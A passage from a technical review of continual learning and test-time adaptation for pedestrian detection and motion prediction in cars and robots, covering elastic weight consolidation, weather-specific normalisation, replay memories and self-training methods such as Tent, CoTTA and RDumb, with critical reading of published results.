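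The weight protection is a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After the first dataset, the developers estimate an importance $F_i$ for each weight $\theta_i$, based on how strongly the loss on that dataset responds to it. During fine-tuning they add a penalty for moving each weight away from its old value $\theta_i^A$:

$$L_{EWC} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^A)^2$$

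Moving a weight with an importance of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as moving one with an importance of 0.1 by the same amount. The network can therefore learn the new dataset mostly by changing weights that mattered little to the old one. The constant $\lambda$ scales the penalty. On CityPersons, the penalty reduced the rise in the overall miss rate (for people up to 35% hidden) from 12.6 points to 8.0, so most of the rise remained.

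The comparison probably overstates the penalty's benefit. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by a grid search, with a different value for each dataset, but report no similar search for the learning rate of plain fine-tuning and no repeated runs. The detector trained with the penalty also did better on the new dataset, with a miss rate of 56.0 on CrowdHuman against 59.0 for plain fine-tuning. A penalty that restrains learning would not normally improve results on new data. It may have prevented overfitting, in which case a lower learning rate or fewer epochs might have given part of the same benefit. The evidence for the loss under plain fine-tuning is stronger, because the loss appears in both directions and at every level of occlusion.

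The paper also compares several detectors by the percentage increase in their miss rate on the first dataset. On CityPersons, a detector based on Swin had the largest increase, 81%, compared with 54% for the Faster R-CNN with ResNet in the table. In the experiments of Witte and colleagues, however, Swin forgot less than ResNet. These results may not conflict, because the same rise in percentage points is a larger percentage increase for a detector that starts with a lower miss rate. A rise from 10% to 18% is an 80% increase but only 8 points, while a rise from 23.4% to 36.0% is a 54% increase and 12.6 points. The rise in points is more useful to developers because it corresponds to the number of people missed.

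None of these figures cover distant people, because the test excludes anyone less than 50 pixels tall. With the 1,000-pixel camera from the earlier example, that means anyone of average height more than about 34 metres away.

In *Using Continual Learning for Real-Time Detection of Vulnerable Road Users*, Nasir, Liaquat and Mahyuddin (2025) claim to have overcome forgetting by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. They trained YOLOv8 on VisDrone, a set of drone images, and then on Caltech Pedestrian, filmed from a car. The classes were pedestrians, other people, bicycles and tricycles. Over these classes, the final detector had a miss rate (100% minus recall) of 22.8% with the Adam optimiser and 21.7% with stochastic gradient descent. A detector trained on Caltech alone had a miss rate of 22.4%.

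All three miss rates come from Caltech, the dataset learned last. The researchers report no score on the VisDrone drone images after the Caltech training, so their experiment does not measure forgetting. The similar results with and without VisDrone show only that the earlier training did not help, although the researchers took them as a sign that the detector had forgotten that dataset. The paper also has no run that used SGD on Caltech alone, which would separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the earlier training. The gain in mAP, from 0.461 to 0.608, may be real, but some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. A precision of 0.889 and a recall of 0.783 give an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of about 0.83, but the paper reports 0.534.

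### Normalisation statistics for each kind of weather

Fine-tuning can change weights that clear-weather detection depends on. Developers can avoid this by leaving those weights unchanged and storing a small separate set of numbers for each condition. Mirza, Masana and colleagues (2022) did this in *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions* with DISC, a method that changes only the statistics in a network's batch normalisation layers.

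These layers keep the signals inside a network on a common scale. For each channel (the output of one learned filter), the layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network updates running estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ during training and normally holds them fixed in use.

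Fog lowers contrast, which changes these statistics. Suppose a channel that responds to vertical edges has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in clear weather, and the edge of a pedestrian gives a value of 4. Normalisation (with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$) turns this into +2. In fog the same edge gives only 2, which the clear-weather statistics turn into 0, the value of an average patch of road. But fog also lowers the channel's mean to 1.2 and its standard deviation to 0.4. Normalising with these fog statistics restores the edge to +2, the signal the later layers learned to use.

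The same mechanism can also cause harm during ordinary fine-tuning. With the usual setting, each new batch contributes 10% to the running mean. After 22 batches of foggy images, the clear-weather mean has less than a tenth of the weight, even if the learning rate is so low that the filters have barely changed.

DISC has two phases.

1. Mirza and colleagues train a detector on clear images and freeze its weights. They then pass a small number of images from another kind of weather through it, let the running statistics settle, and store the resulting means and variances. This needs no labels.
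2. In use, the system identifies the weather and loads the matching statistics into the original detector. When the weather clears, it loads the original ones.

Because nothing else changes, the restored clear-weather detector gives exactly the same output as before for every image. Neither distillation nor a weight penalty can guarantee this.

The researchers tested DISC with YOLOv3 on KITTI, adding simulated fog with 30 metres of visibility, heavy rain and snow to real images. They report running averages over all the conditions so far. For methods that never alter their results on earlier conditions, subtraction gives the approximate score for each condition. All four methods below score 91.7 in clear weather.

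| What changes for each condition | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 68 | 22 |
| Normalisation statistics (DISC) | 41 | 74 | 32 |
| The detection heads | 31 | 68 | 25 |
| The whole detector | 22 | 87 | 85 |

DISC improved the detector in all three conditions and beat retraining the detection heads, the final layers that output the boxes. In snow, however, it remained more than 50 points behind a detector trained for snow, probably because DISC keeps the weights fixed. New statistics only rescale the responses of existing filters, so the detector still lacks filters for features it never learned to use, such as the outline of a person seen through dense flakes.

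In the fog column, a detector trained specifically for fog scored lower than one that had never seen fog. But a detector trained jointly on clear and foggy images averaged 95.3 over the two conditions, so it must have scored at least 90 in fog. Detectors can clearly learn to handle fog this dense from these images, so the training of the fog-only detector probably went wrong, and DISC's lead over it is weak evidence for DISC.

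Plain fine-tuning beat DISC overall when the researchers let each round of training run to completion. After all four conditions, the fine-tuned detector averaged 76.2 and DISC averaged 59.7, so what the fine-tuned detector learned about bad weather outweighed what it forgot. DISC did better overall when training made only a single pass over each new condition. After one pass over the fog images, the fine-tuned detector averaged 34.0 over clear and foggy weather. Its clear-weather score, previously 91.7, could therefore be at most 68, and only if it scored zero in fog.

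Mirza and colleagues plotted results for cars, pedestrians and cyclists separately. All three classes lost accuracy in fog, cyclists the most. The researchers recommended that future work on bad weather concentrate on pedestrians, because accuracy for that class fell short of joint training. But the plots show running averages, so a drop after fog can come from poor detection in fog, forgetting, or both. The drop cannot come from forgetting with DISC, and the plots do not separate the two causes for fine-tuning.

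DISC also depends on identifying the weather correctly, for which Mirza and colleagues suggest a rain sensor or a separate classifier. When they tested the wrong statistics, detection in snow was worse with fog statistics than with clear-weather ones. Real roads also have many mixed conditions, such as wet snow at dusk. The simulated weather changes the image but doesn't add the umbrellas and hoods that people use in bad weather.

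### A second detection head

Zhang and Mueller (2022) keep old weights in a different way in *CLAIRE*. They want a car to learn from a near miss within minutes. If the car detects an object late and has to brake hard, it could label the object in earlier recorded frames, where it still looked small, and train on those images. They had not yet built the automatic labelling, so their experiments used labelled images from COCO.

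The detector has a backbone, which extracts features, and a base head, which turns them into boxes. CLAIRE leaves both unchanged, adds a second head and trains it on 20 new images per class. In use, a gate activates the second head for the class that the base head scores highest and for any class whose score is within 10% of that score. If the base head finds nothing, the gate activates the second head for all classes. The system then outputs whichever prediction has the higher probability.

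On the new images, recall rose by between 17% and 59%, depending on the class. Zhang and Mueller had trained the second head on those images, so this mostly measures memorisation. On images that neither head had seen, average recall rose by 1.1% and average precision over all classes fell by 3.4%. On the original training images, recall changed by 0.1% and precision differed by 4.3%. Running both heads took about 22 milliseconds per image instead of 19.

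These small losses reveal a weakness that DISC does not have in clear weather. The second head can override the first, so the old outputs can change even though the old weights are intact. If the base head gives a person a probability of 0.7 and the second head calls the same region a traffic sign at 0.8, the final output is a traffic sign. A safer gate might allow the second head to add pedestrians but never remove one, though this would cause more false alarms. CLAIRE identifies its 13 classes only by number, and its results may not cover people, because the largest class in the experiment has fewer than 20,000 training objects, while COCO contains more than 250,000 labelled people.

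Khan and colleagues also tested a detector on nuScenes that froze its old parts and added new ones. Its score for the group that included pedestrians fell from 22.0 at the second stage to 0.0 after the third, which is a further warning about relying on separate parts. If the old parts did stay frozen, the newer outputs must have displaced the old detections somewhere before scoring.

### Rare classes in a continuous stream

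In most of these experiments, developers know when one condition ends and the next begins, and they can train the detector on the new images many times. But a car's camera provides a stream in which day turns gradually into night and some classes of object rarely appear.

Verwimp, Yang and colleagues (2022) built the *CLAD* benchmark for this from the labelled SODA10M images. It has a detection test with a sequence of conditions and an online classification test that keeps the images in the order they were recorded, over three days and three nights. For the classification test, as *AR-TTA* (2023) describes, they cut out the labelled boxes, discarded those under 1,024 pixels, and shrank the rest to 32 by 32 pixels. With the example camera, this excludes a pedestrian half a metre wide beyond about 29 metres. The test also gives the model every object already boxed, so it cannot measure the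 most dangerous error, which is the detector failing to box a person.

Zhuang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models*, used SODA10M to study class imbalance. Cars make up 55% of the training objects and tricycles 0.3%, or about 183 cars for each tricycle. A model that always answered "car" would be right more than half the time. The researchers therefore weighted the six classes equally when averaging accuracy, which would give that model only 17%.

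Their approach removes forgetting by construction. A large pretrained network with frozen weights turns each image into a list of features. A simple linear classifier $W$, fitted by ridge regression, then maps the features $X_k$ of each batch $k$ to the labels $Y_k$:

$$W = \Big(\sum_k X_k^\top X_k + \gamma I\Big)^{-1}\sum_k X_k^\top Y_k$$

Here $\gamma$ limits the size of the weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. Batches can be added to the two sums one at a time, in any order. After the last batch, the classifier is identical to one trained on all the data at once, and no images have to be stored.

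Even so, an earlier classifier of this type, ACIL, averaged only 55.0%. The method does not forget, so the score is probably low because every example counts equally in the sums, and 183 cars outweigh one tricycle. Zhuang and colleagues raised the score to 66.3% by balancing the classes. They keep a running mean and spread of the features for each class, and draw artificial features from a normal distribution until the class has as many examples as cars. They use these features only to fit a separate copy of the classifier for prediction, so the running sums contain only real data.

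The comparison may have put the other methods at a disadvantage. Those trained by gradient descent all used the same learning rate, and one that stored 1,000 old images scored only 41.6%, while a distillation method that stored none scored 61.0%. The improvement over ACIL comes from a fairer comparison, since both methods use the same frozen network and the same kind of classifier.

A test for forgetting can show no loss even when the detector has performed poorly on a rare group of pedestrians from the start. Wheelchair users may be as rare in the data stream as tricycles, and if the labels call both walkers and wheelchair users "pedestrian", balancing the classes does not help the rarer group. Artificial features have a related limit, because they only vary around examples the network has already seen.

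## A robot that learns pedestrian movement while it drives

A system that predicts where pedestrians will walk can learn without the usual expense of paying people to draw labels, because a few seconds after each prediction it can see where the person went. Knoedler, Salmi and colleagues (2022) used this in *Improving Pedestrian Prediction Models with Self-Supervised Continual Learning* to let a mobile robot keep learning each time it entered a new environment.

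Their network predicts the motion of people the robot has already detected and tracked. Forgetting therefore cannot make the robot miss a person, but it can make the network wrong about where that person will be in three seconds, and the Tempe crash showed how important that prediction is. The experiment is relevant to detectors because the robot learns from its own stream of data, the labels are generated automatically, and the researchers measured forgetting with and without two common remedies. However, the measurements come from simulation and an external tracking system. The run on the robot's own sensors produced only example pictures.

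### The learning loop

The researchers first train the network for 60 epochs on ETH and UCY, two public datasets of pedestrian tracks. For each person, the network takes in their velocity, a map of the obstacles around them, and the relative positions and velocities of nearby people. It predicts the person's velocity over the next three seconds, in 0.2-second steps. The robot then repeats a loop in each new environment.

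1. It watches for 200 seconds and saves the network's inputs for everyone it tracks.
2. Three seconds after each moment, it looks up how the person moved and saves this as the label.
3. It trains the network for 250 epochs on the new examples and a small memory of old ones. A penalty holds back changes to weights that mattered in earlier environments.
4. It saves the new weights and an estimate of how much each one matters.
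5. It moves 20 random examples into the memory, which holds 100, and deletes the rest. If the memory is full, they replace 20 random old ones.

The quality of these labels depends on the tracks. A person the detector misses leaves no track, so the network never trains on how that person moved. If the tracker confuses two people who cross paths, the label joins one person's past movement to the other's future movement.

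### How much the network forgot

The robot learned three simulated environments in different orders. In "square", three people walk clockwise around a corridor and three walk anticlockwise. In "obstacle", people walk towards each other through a space full of obstacles, and in "hall", they make way for each other in an open space.

The researchers measured average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions, and final displacement error, which is that distance at the end of the three seconds. The forgotten error is the average rise in either measure on earlier environments after training on later ones. It is similar to backward transfer, except that a positive value is bad.

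The table gives the forgotten error in metres, listing the average displacement error before the final displacement error. "Replay" means training on the memory of old examples.

| Order of environments | Plain training | Penalty only | Replay only | Penalty and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, obstacle, hall | 0.12 / 0.31 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.02 / 0.07 |
| Obstacle, square, hall | 0.10 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
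| Hall, obstacle, square | 0.20 / 0.51 | 0.12 / 0.33 | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Obstacle, hall, square | 0.18 / 0.52 | 0.10 / 0.27 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.08 |
| Real people: square, obstacle, hall | 0.24 / 0.58 | 0.19 / 0.42 | not tested | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| Real people: obstacle, square, hall | 0.21 / 0.50 | 0.12 / 0.31 | not tested | 0.05 / 0.11 |

An extra error of half a metre, about the width of a person, can change whether the robot predicts that someone will step into its path. Plain training added 0.40 metres to the final error, averaged over the four simulated orders. The penalty alone prevented 38% of this rise, replay alone 75%, and the two together 84%.

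Replay accounted for most of the benefit, and it is unclear whether the penalty added anything. For the one order with published significance tests, the combined method was not significantly better than replay alone in any environment (the lowest p-value was 0.09). The researchers expect larger differences with more environments. Their tests with real people did not include replay alone, so they cannot show whether the penalty helped.

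Even the network with plain training remained more accurate than a simple rule that assumes everyone keeps the same velocity. At the end of each simulated sequence, the network's final error over all three environments was between 0.47 and 0.63 metres, compared with 1.09 to 1.24 metres for the rule. The rule ignores obstacles, so it was at a disadvantage in these environments.

The changes in error also vary widely around the averages. In the first row, plain training raised the final error by an average of 0.31 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.74. If this is the spread over individual predictions, as seems likely, the error in some of them grew by more than a metre.

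Three environments are also too few to test the memory properly. According to the published algorithm, the memory starts empty and gains 20 examples per environment, so it held at most 60 and discarded none. Once it is full, each update replaces a fifth of it at random. The 20 examples from a given environment would shrink to about two after ten more updates (20 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 2.1).

### Elastic weight consolidation

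The penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that reduced forgetting by about a third in the CityPersons experiment. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to a set of springs that tie each weight to its old value. Training minimises the loss on the new data, $L_{new}$, plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{old})^2$, so the importance $F_i$ sets the stiffness of each spring. In the version that Knoedler and colleagues use, it is the squared gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the $N$ old examples:

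$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y_n \mid x_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Moving a weight away from its trained value raises the loss on old tasks more when that loss curves more sharply there. The average squared gradient approximates this curvature, and half the curvature times the squared change in the weight approximates the rise in loss. The penalty is therefore an estimate of the damage to old tasks, calculated without the old data.

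In the original experiments on handwritten digits, equally stiff springs protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second, while EWC allowed it to learn both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on digits, though it makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

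Results also depend on how the programmer computes $F_i$. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways to compute it on small photographs split into five tasks. The exact calculation gave 84.9% accuracy, a shortcut from popular software libraries gave 83.4%, and training without EWC gave 69.5%. On digits, the best $\lambda$ for the shortcut was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact calculation, so a team cannot safely copy the value of one million that Knoedler and colleagues used.

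### Why the penalty protects rare classes poorly

Because importance is an average over old examples, a class that appears in few of them contributes little to it. Let $s$ be the share of old frames that contain a pedestrian. The average splits into two parts:

$$F_i = s\,F_i^{ped} + (1-s)\,F_i^{other}$$

If pedestrians appear in 1% of frames, their term is multiplied by 0.01. This does little harm to a weight that car detection also uses, because the second term protects it. Weights that only pedestrian detection uses are at risk, because their $F_i^{other}$ is close to zero.

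For example, such a weight might have an importance of 50 on pedestrian frames and an average importance of 0.5 over all frames. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the new data pull on the weight with a constant gradient of 0.05, the weight stops moving where the spring's pull equals this gradient, at a distance of $0.05/F_i$.

- With the pedestrian importance of 50, it moves by 0.001, and the loss on pedestrian frames rises by ½ × 50 × 0.001² = 0.000025.
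- With the averaged importance of 0.5, it moves by 0.1, and the loss on pedestrian frames rises by ½ × 50 × 0.1² = 0.25.

The weight moves 100 times as far and causes 10,000 times as much damage. Real networks do not follow this approximation over large distances, but it shows how quickly protection weakens as a class becomes rarer. Raising $\lambda$ by a factor of 100 would restore the spring on this weight but make every other spring 100 times stiffer, leaving the network little room to learn.

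In a sense EWC is working as intended here, because it preserves the average loss over old frames, and pedestrians barely affect that average. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) describes a similar problem over time, in which averaging importance over two batches of training data weakens the protection of a weight that matters to only one of them.

A further weakness is that importance nearly vanishes when the network is confident and correct, as *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows. The gradient on the raw score is $p - y$, the predicted probability minus the label, and importance depends on its square. If a detector has a confidence of 0.95 for cars and 0.7 for pedestrians, the squares are 0.0025 and 0.09. Each pedestrian then counts 36 times as much as each car, which offsets part of the hundredfold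 dilution. The offset disappears as the detector gets better at recognising pedestrians.

Liu and Chang fix the problem by reversing the sign of the raw scores while computing importance, so that confident, correct predictions count most. Their method still averages over all examples, and their image datasets have the same number of training images in each class, so the method may not help a rare class.

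Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020), in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, measured how the rarity of a class affects forgetting. They trained a classifier to name the objects in COCO photographs, introducing 70 classes in four batches. With both EWC and replay from a random memory, the classifier forgot rare classes more than common ones. With EWC, the normalised forgetting score, based on mAP, was 0.8 for classes with more than 900 training images and 9.0 for classes with fewer than 200. With replay, the scores were 8.9 and 23.2. The two methods are hard to compare with each other because EWC worked poorly until they froze all but the last layer.

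A direct remedy is to estimate a second set of importances on pedestrian frames alone and add a separate penalty:

$$L = L_{new} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{old})^2 + \frac{\lambda_{ped}}{2}\sum_i F_i^{ped}\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{old})^2$$

The second penalty does not shrink when pedestrians are rare, and developers can set its strength separately. It would probably need few frames. In van de Ven's test on photographs, importances computed from 500 random examples gave 84.6%, almost as good as using all of them. Pedestrian frames also contain cars and buildings, so computing the importances from only the pedestrian boxes' part of the loss would be better still.

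No published work seems to test this remedy. The most similar method is *Cs2K* (2024), a segmentation method that merges the old and new versions of a network using an estimate of how much each weight matters to the old classes. It treats the old classes as one group, so a rare class could still have little influence on the estimate.

### Choosing which frames to store

Replay avoids estimating importance because the network trains on real old examples. The difficulty is deciding which examples to keep. The standard method, reservoir sampling, gives each of the $n$ frames seen so far the same chance, $m/n$, of being in a memory that holds $m$ frames. The system does not need to know how long the stream will be or when conditions change, but the memory ends up with the same mix of frames as the stream.

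Suppose a car has recorded 100,000 frames, of which 1,000 contain a pedestrian, and can store only 1,000 frames. If it chooses them at random, it will store about ten pedestrian frames on average, and five or fewer about one time in 15. If each training step replays ten stored frames, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, about nine in ten steps will replay no pedestrian frames.

Kim and colleagues instead give each class a share of the memory that depends on its count $n_i$ and a chosen power $\rho$:

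$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\rho}}{\sum_j n_j^{\rho}}$$

A power of 1 reproduces the stream's proportions, and a power of 0 gives every class the same share. In the table, frames with and without pedestrians are the two classes. The table also includes a simpler rule that a developer could use, a fixed reserve of 200 places.

| How the 1,000 places are divided | Pedestrian frames | Other frames | Chance that ten replayed frames include a pedestrian |
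|---|---|---|---|
| At random ($\rho = 1$) | 10 | 990 | 10% |
| By square root ($\rho = 0.5$) | 91 | 909 | 61% |
| 200 reserved for pedestrians | 200 | 800 | 89% |
| Equally ($\rho = 0$) | 500 | 500 | 99.9% |

The fixed reserve takes 190 places from the other frames, or 19% of their share. The actual loss is smaller because pedestrian frames usually show cars as well. In the COCO experiment, nearly equal shares raised mAP on rare classes from 26.9 to 39.7 and lowered it on common classes only from 67.9 to 67.5. Joint training with one pass over all the data reached 24.2 on the rare classes, so retraining on everything does not necessarily protect them.

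Developers have to reserve room in memory for pedestrian frames while the data are coming in. If the memory holds only ten pedestrian frames, replaying them more often makes the network memorise those ten scenes. *Beyond Expert Replay* (2026) likewise argues that resampling or reweighting stored examples cannot teach a robot arm how to respond to scenes that were never stored.

A reserve also requires knowing which frames contain pedestrians. A car that labels its own data will label a frame as an ordinary street scene if its detector missed the pedestrian. *Prior-free Balanced Replay* (2024) chooses examples using the network's uncertainty instead of class counts. That may help when the detector is unsure, but not when it confidently treats a person as background. Replaying pedestrians far more often than they appear on the road could also cause more false alarms, so a team would have to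 check precision as well as recall.

Every example that Knoedler and colleagues' robot learns from shows a pedestrian, so the rare groups are kinds of movement, and reserving a share of the stored examples for pedestrians would not protect them. If people in wheelchairs make up 1% of the examples in an environment, there is an 82% chance that the 20 examples stored at random include none of them (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

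### Replay results from 2025 and 2026

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2C*, tested a memory of stored examples, chosen in two ways, for a network that predicts the paths of vehicles. The network learned up to eight intersections, roundabouts and merging lanes in sequence and saw each new example once. Half of the memory's 2,000 places held randomly chosen examples. In the other half, a new example was more likely to replace an old one if its gradient pointed in a different direction from those already stored. The method also stored the network's original output for each example and penalised departures from it, which is a form of distillation.

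Random choice is not enough because it keeps few examples from small datasets. One Chinese roundabout supplied 3,400 of about 253,000 training examples in the study's longest sequence, so it would get about 13 of the 1,000 random places in memory. The mixed memory reduced forgetting by 22.71% on average, so most of the forgetting remained. The experiments covered only vehicles, but choosing examples for variety might also preserve unusual pedestrians without anyone having to identify them. It could also favour mislabelled examples, because they produce unusual gradients too.

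Most of the 2026 work on robots concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares replay memories of 0.2%, 2% and 20% and finds that pretraining makes these models resistant to forgetting. *Beyond Expert Replay* is less reassuring about small memories. In one example, a robot learned to put a bowl on a stove and later to put it on a cabinet. When given the stove instruction again, it could head for the cabinet.

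According to the literature review in *RIFAR* (2026), replay has also reduced forgetting on physical robots, and a method called PHASER divides the memory among the phases of a task, much as a reserve divides it among classes. These experiments test whether a robot arm completes its task. A large pretrained network may also help a car retain pedestrian detection, but a robot's continued ability to pick up a bowl is weak evidence for that.

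## Perception that adapts to its own predictions

A robot that predicts where people will walk can check each prediction a few seconds later, but a detector has no such check. If it misses a pedestrian on a foggy evening, nothing in the camera data marks the miss as an error. Test-time adaptation still updates a model during use, training it on unlabelled incoming data with a signal computed from its own predictions. This is appealing for a car because the detector could adjust to fog as it arrives, before anyone has labelled an image or released a new version.

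Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. The model starts from weights trained before release and cannot use its original training data, which rules out most forms of replay. It processes each batch of images once, usually with a single update, and receives no signal when conditions change. They warn that the model can lose abilities it had at release, and that early mistakes can feed into later updates and grow.

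### Two ways to train without labels

Tent, a method from 2021, makes a model more confident. For each image it computes the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

which is zero when the model is certain and largest when every class is equally likely. Tent recalculates the statistics of the normalisation layers from the incoming images and trains those layers' scale and shift to lower the entropy. This helps if the model's leading guess is usually right.

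Tent's designers built it for classifiers, but the same rule is easy to apply to a detector's "pedestrian" output, with raw score $z$ and confidence $p$:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

The raw score is positive above a confidence of 0.5 and negative below it, and training moves it further from zero. The detector's confidence in a pedestrian therefore rises towards 1 if it starts at 0.6, but falls towards 0 if it starts at 0.4. Every pedestrian below 0.5 thus becomes a training example for "no pedestrian". The push towards 0 is strongest at a confidence of about 0.18, where the detector has some evidence of a person but not enough.

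CoTTA, from 2022, uses pseudo-labels, which are labels produced by a model instead of a person.

1. The system makes two copies of the trained model, a teacher and a student.
2. The teacher predicts the classes in a new image. If confidence is low, the system averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of the image, for example flipped or resized ones.
3. The student trains to match the result.
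4. The teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the student's.
5. The system returns 0.1% of the weights to their original values.

If the teacher gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.1 and the student gives 0.3, the gradient on the student's raw score is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training lowers the score. This is the missing-label problem again, except that the label is now missing from the model's own predictions. Averaging the teacher's predictions over altered copies of an image can correct occasional errors, but it does not help if the teacher classifies a person in a dark coat as road in every copy.

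The same training also raises the model's confidence in weak pedestrian detections, so adaptation can lower the miss rate as well as raise it.

### A toy model of the loop

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each round of self-labelling raises the miss rate for pedestrians by a fifth. A miss rate of 10% becomes 12%, then 14.4%, then 17.3%. After $n$ rounds it is

$$m_n = 0.10 \times 1.2^{\,n}$$

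and it doubles in about four rounds, since ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 3.8. The factor of 1.2 is invented, and a real factor would change from round to round. With a factor of 0.9, the loop would work in the pedestrians' favour and reduce the miss rate to 8.1% in two rounds.

There are two obvious ways to stop the growth. If the system restores the original weights after every third round, the miss rate never exceeds 17.3%. If a fixed model that misses 10% always supplies the labels, and the student misses a fifth more than that model, the student's miss rate stays at 12% because its errors never enter the labels. Researchers have tested both methods.

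### Failure over long streams

Errors that build up slowly do not show in a short test. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) therefore built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual benchmark. Each image has two kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and over the stream one fades out as the other grows. They chose the mixtures to keep an unadapted network's accuracy constant, so any decline comes from the adaptation.

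The table gives mean accuracy in identifying the object in an image from 1,000 classes. The long-stream figures are for medium difficulty.

| Method | Usual benchmark | Long streams |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

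ETA lowers entropy as Tent does, but trains only on images for which the model's prediction is fairly confident and differs from its earlier predictions. EATA adds a penalty to ETA for moving weights away from their original values, much like elastic weight consolidation. On the usual benchmark, the penalty seems to worsen results by two points. On the long streams, ETA, which lacks this penalty, did far worse than a network that never adapted.

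RDumb uses ETA's training rule and restores the original weights every 1,000 updates. It matched or beat the more elaborate methods in nearly every comparison. EATA was ahead on two of the stronger networks, but by less than half a percentage point. On one vision transformer, RDumb averaged 50.2%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted network and 38.5% for EATA.

For a car, another advantage of a reset is that it restores exactly the weights the developers tested. Between resets, the car may be using weights they never tested. One thousand updates with 64 images each take about 36 minutes if the car trains on every frame of a 30-frame-per-second camera, and the car can encounter many pedestrians in that time. Resetting on a fixed schedule can also discard useful adaptation in the middle of a snowstorm.

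*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead resets the model when its predictions drift too far, measured by their entropy or by the change in their distribution. This raised accuracy by two to three points over RDumb. The nine test streams had one million images each, making this a shorter test than the one that revealed the earlier methods' failures.

Press and colleagues use "collapse" for any fall below the accuracy of the unadapted model. Here it means, more narrowly, that the model predicts only a few classes. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, track this with the effective number of classes in recent pseudo-labels, which is the exponential of the pseudo-labels' entropy. Two classes used equally count as 2, and two classes used 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4. In their experiments, errors tended to rise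 as this number fell. A car could monitor the number without labels, but it may also be low because the road is empty.

### A teacher that stays fixed

CoTTA's teacher changes slowly, which should protect its labels from the student's mistakes. But after $n$ updates, the original weights make up only $0.999^n$ of the teacher, which is half after 693 updates and 1% after about 4,600. The rest comes from versions of the student, all of which trained on the teacher's labels.

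Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested the effect of never updating the teacher. Using only CoTTA's training rule, without its other safeguards, they adapted a network to a sequence of 15 image corruptions. After one pass through the sequence, accuracy was similar with an updated teacher (27.3%) and a fixed one (28.8%). Over 20 passes, accuracy averaged 7.9% with the updated teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one, compared with 18.0% without adaptation.

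They also measured negative flips, which are images that the original model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. The rate of negative flips rose over time in most experiments with moving teachers but stayed level in those with fixed teachers.

A fixed teacher limits how much the student can learn. With the complete CoTTA method and batches of 64 images, accuracy over 20 passes was 52.8% with a moving teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. The moving teacher's advantage may not last. In another test, an even slower-moving teacher did better than the fixed one over 20 passes but much worse over 100 passes. Developers do not know how long a car will drive before its next reset or update, so they cannot safely tune the teacher's speed on a stream of one length.

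The moving teacher performed worse with small batches, which matters for a car with only a few cameras. With ten images per batch, CoTTA averaged 16.9% accuracy over five long benchmarks, against 36.4% without adaptation. Keeping the teacher fixed raised the average to 42.1%, but updating the normalisation statistics alone gave the same result, so the pseudo-labels added nothing on average. A different fixed-teacher method, based on AdaContrast, reached 48.8%, which suggests that learning from unlabelled images can be worthwhile.

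### Street scenes over repeated rounds

In all those tests, the network assigns one class to each image. In *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) worked with street scenes, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. Their score was mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true regions is divided by the number of pixels in either region. The results are then averaged over 19 classes, which include "person" and "rider".

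Lee and colleagues trained networks on clear daytime images, then had them adapt to four artificial conditions in turn (brightness, fog, frost and snow), and repeated the cycle ten times. The scores below are for the brightened images, and the last row shows their own method, CoTICA.

| Method and network | Unadapted | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, DeepLabV3+ | 60.4 | 70.1 | 39.2 |
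| Tent, SegFormer | 75.7 | 75.6 | 66.5 |
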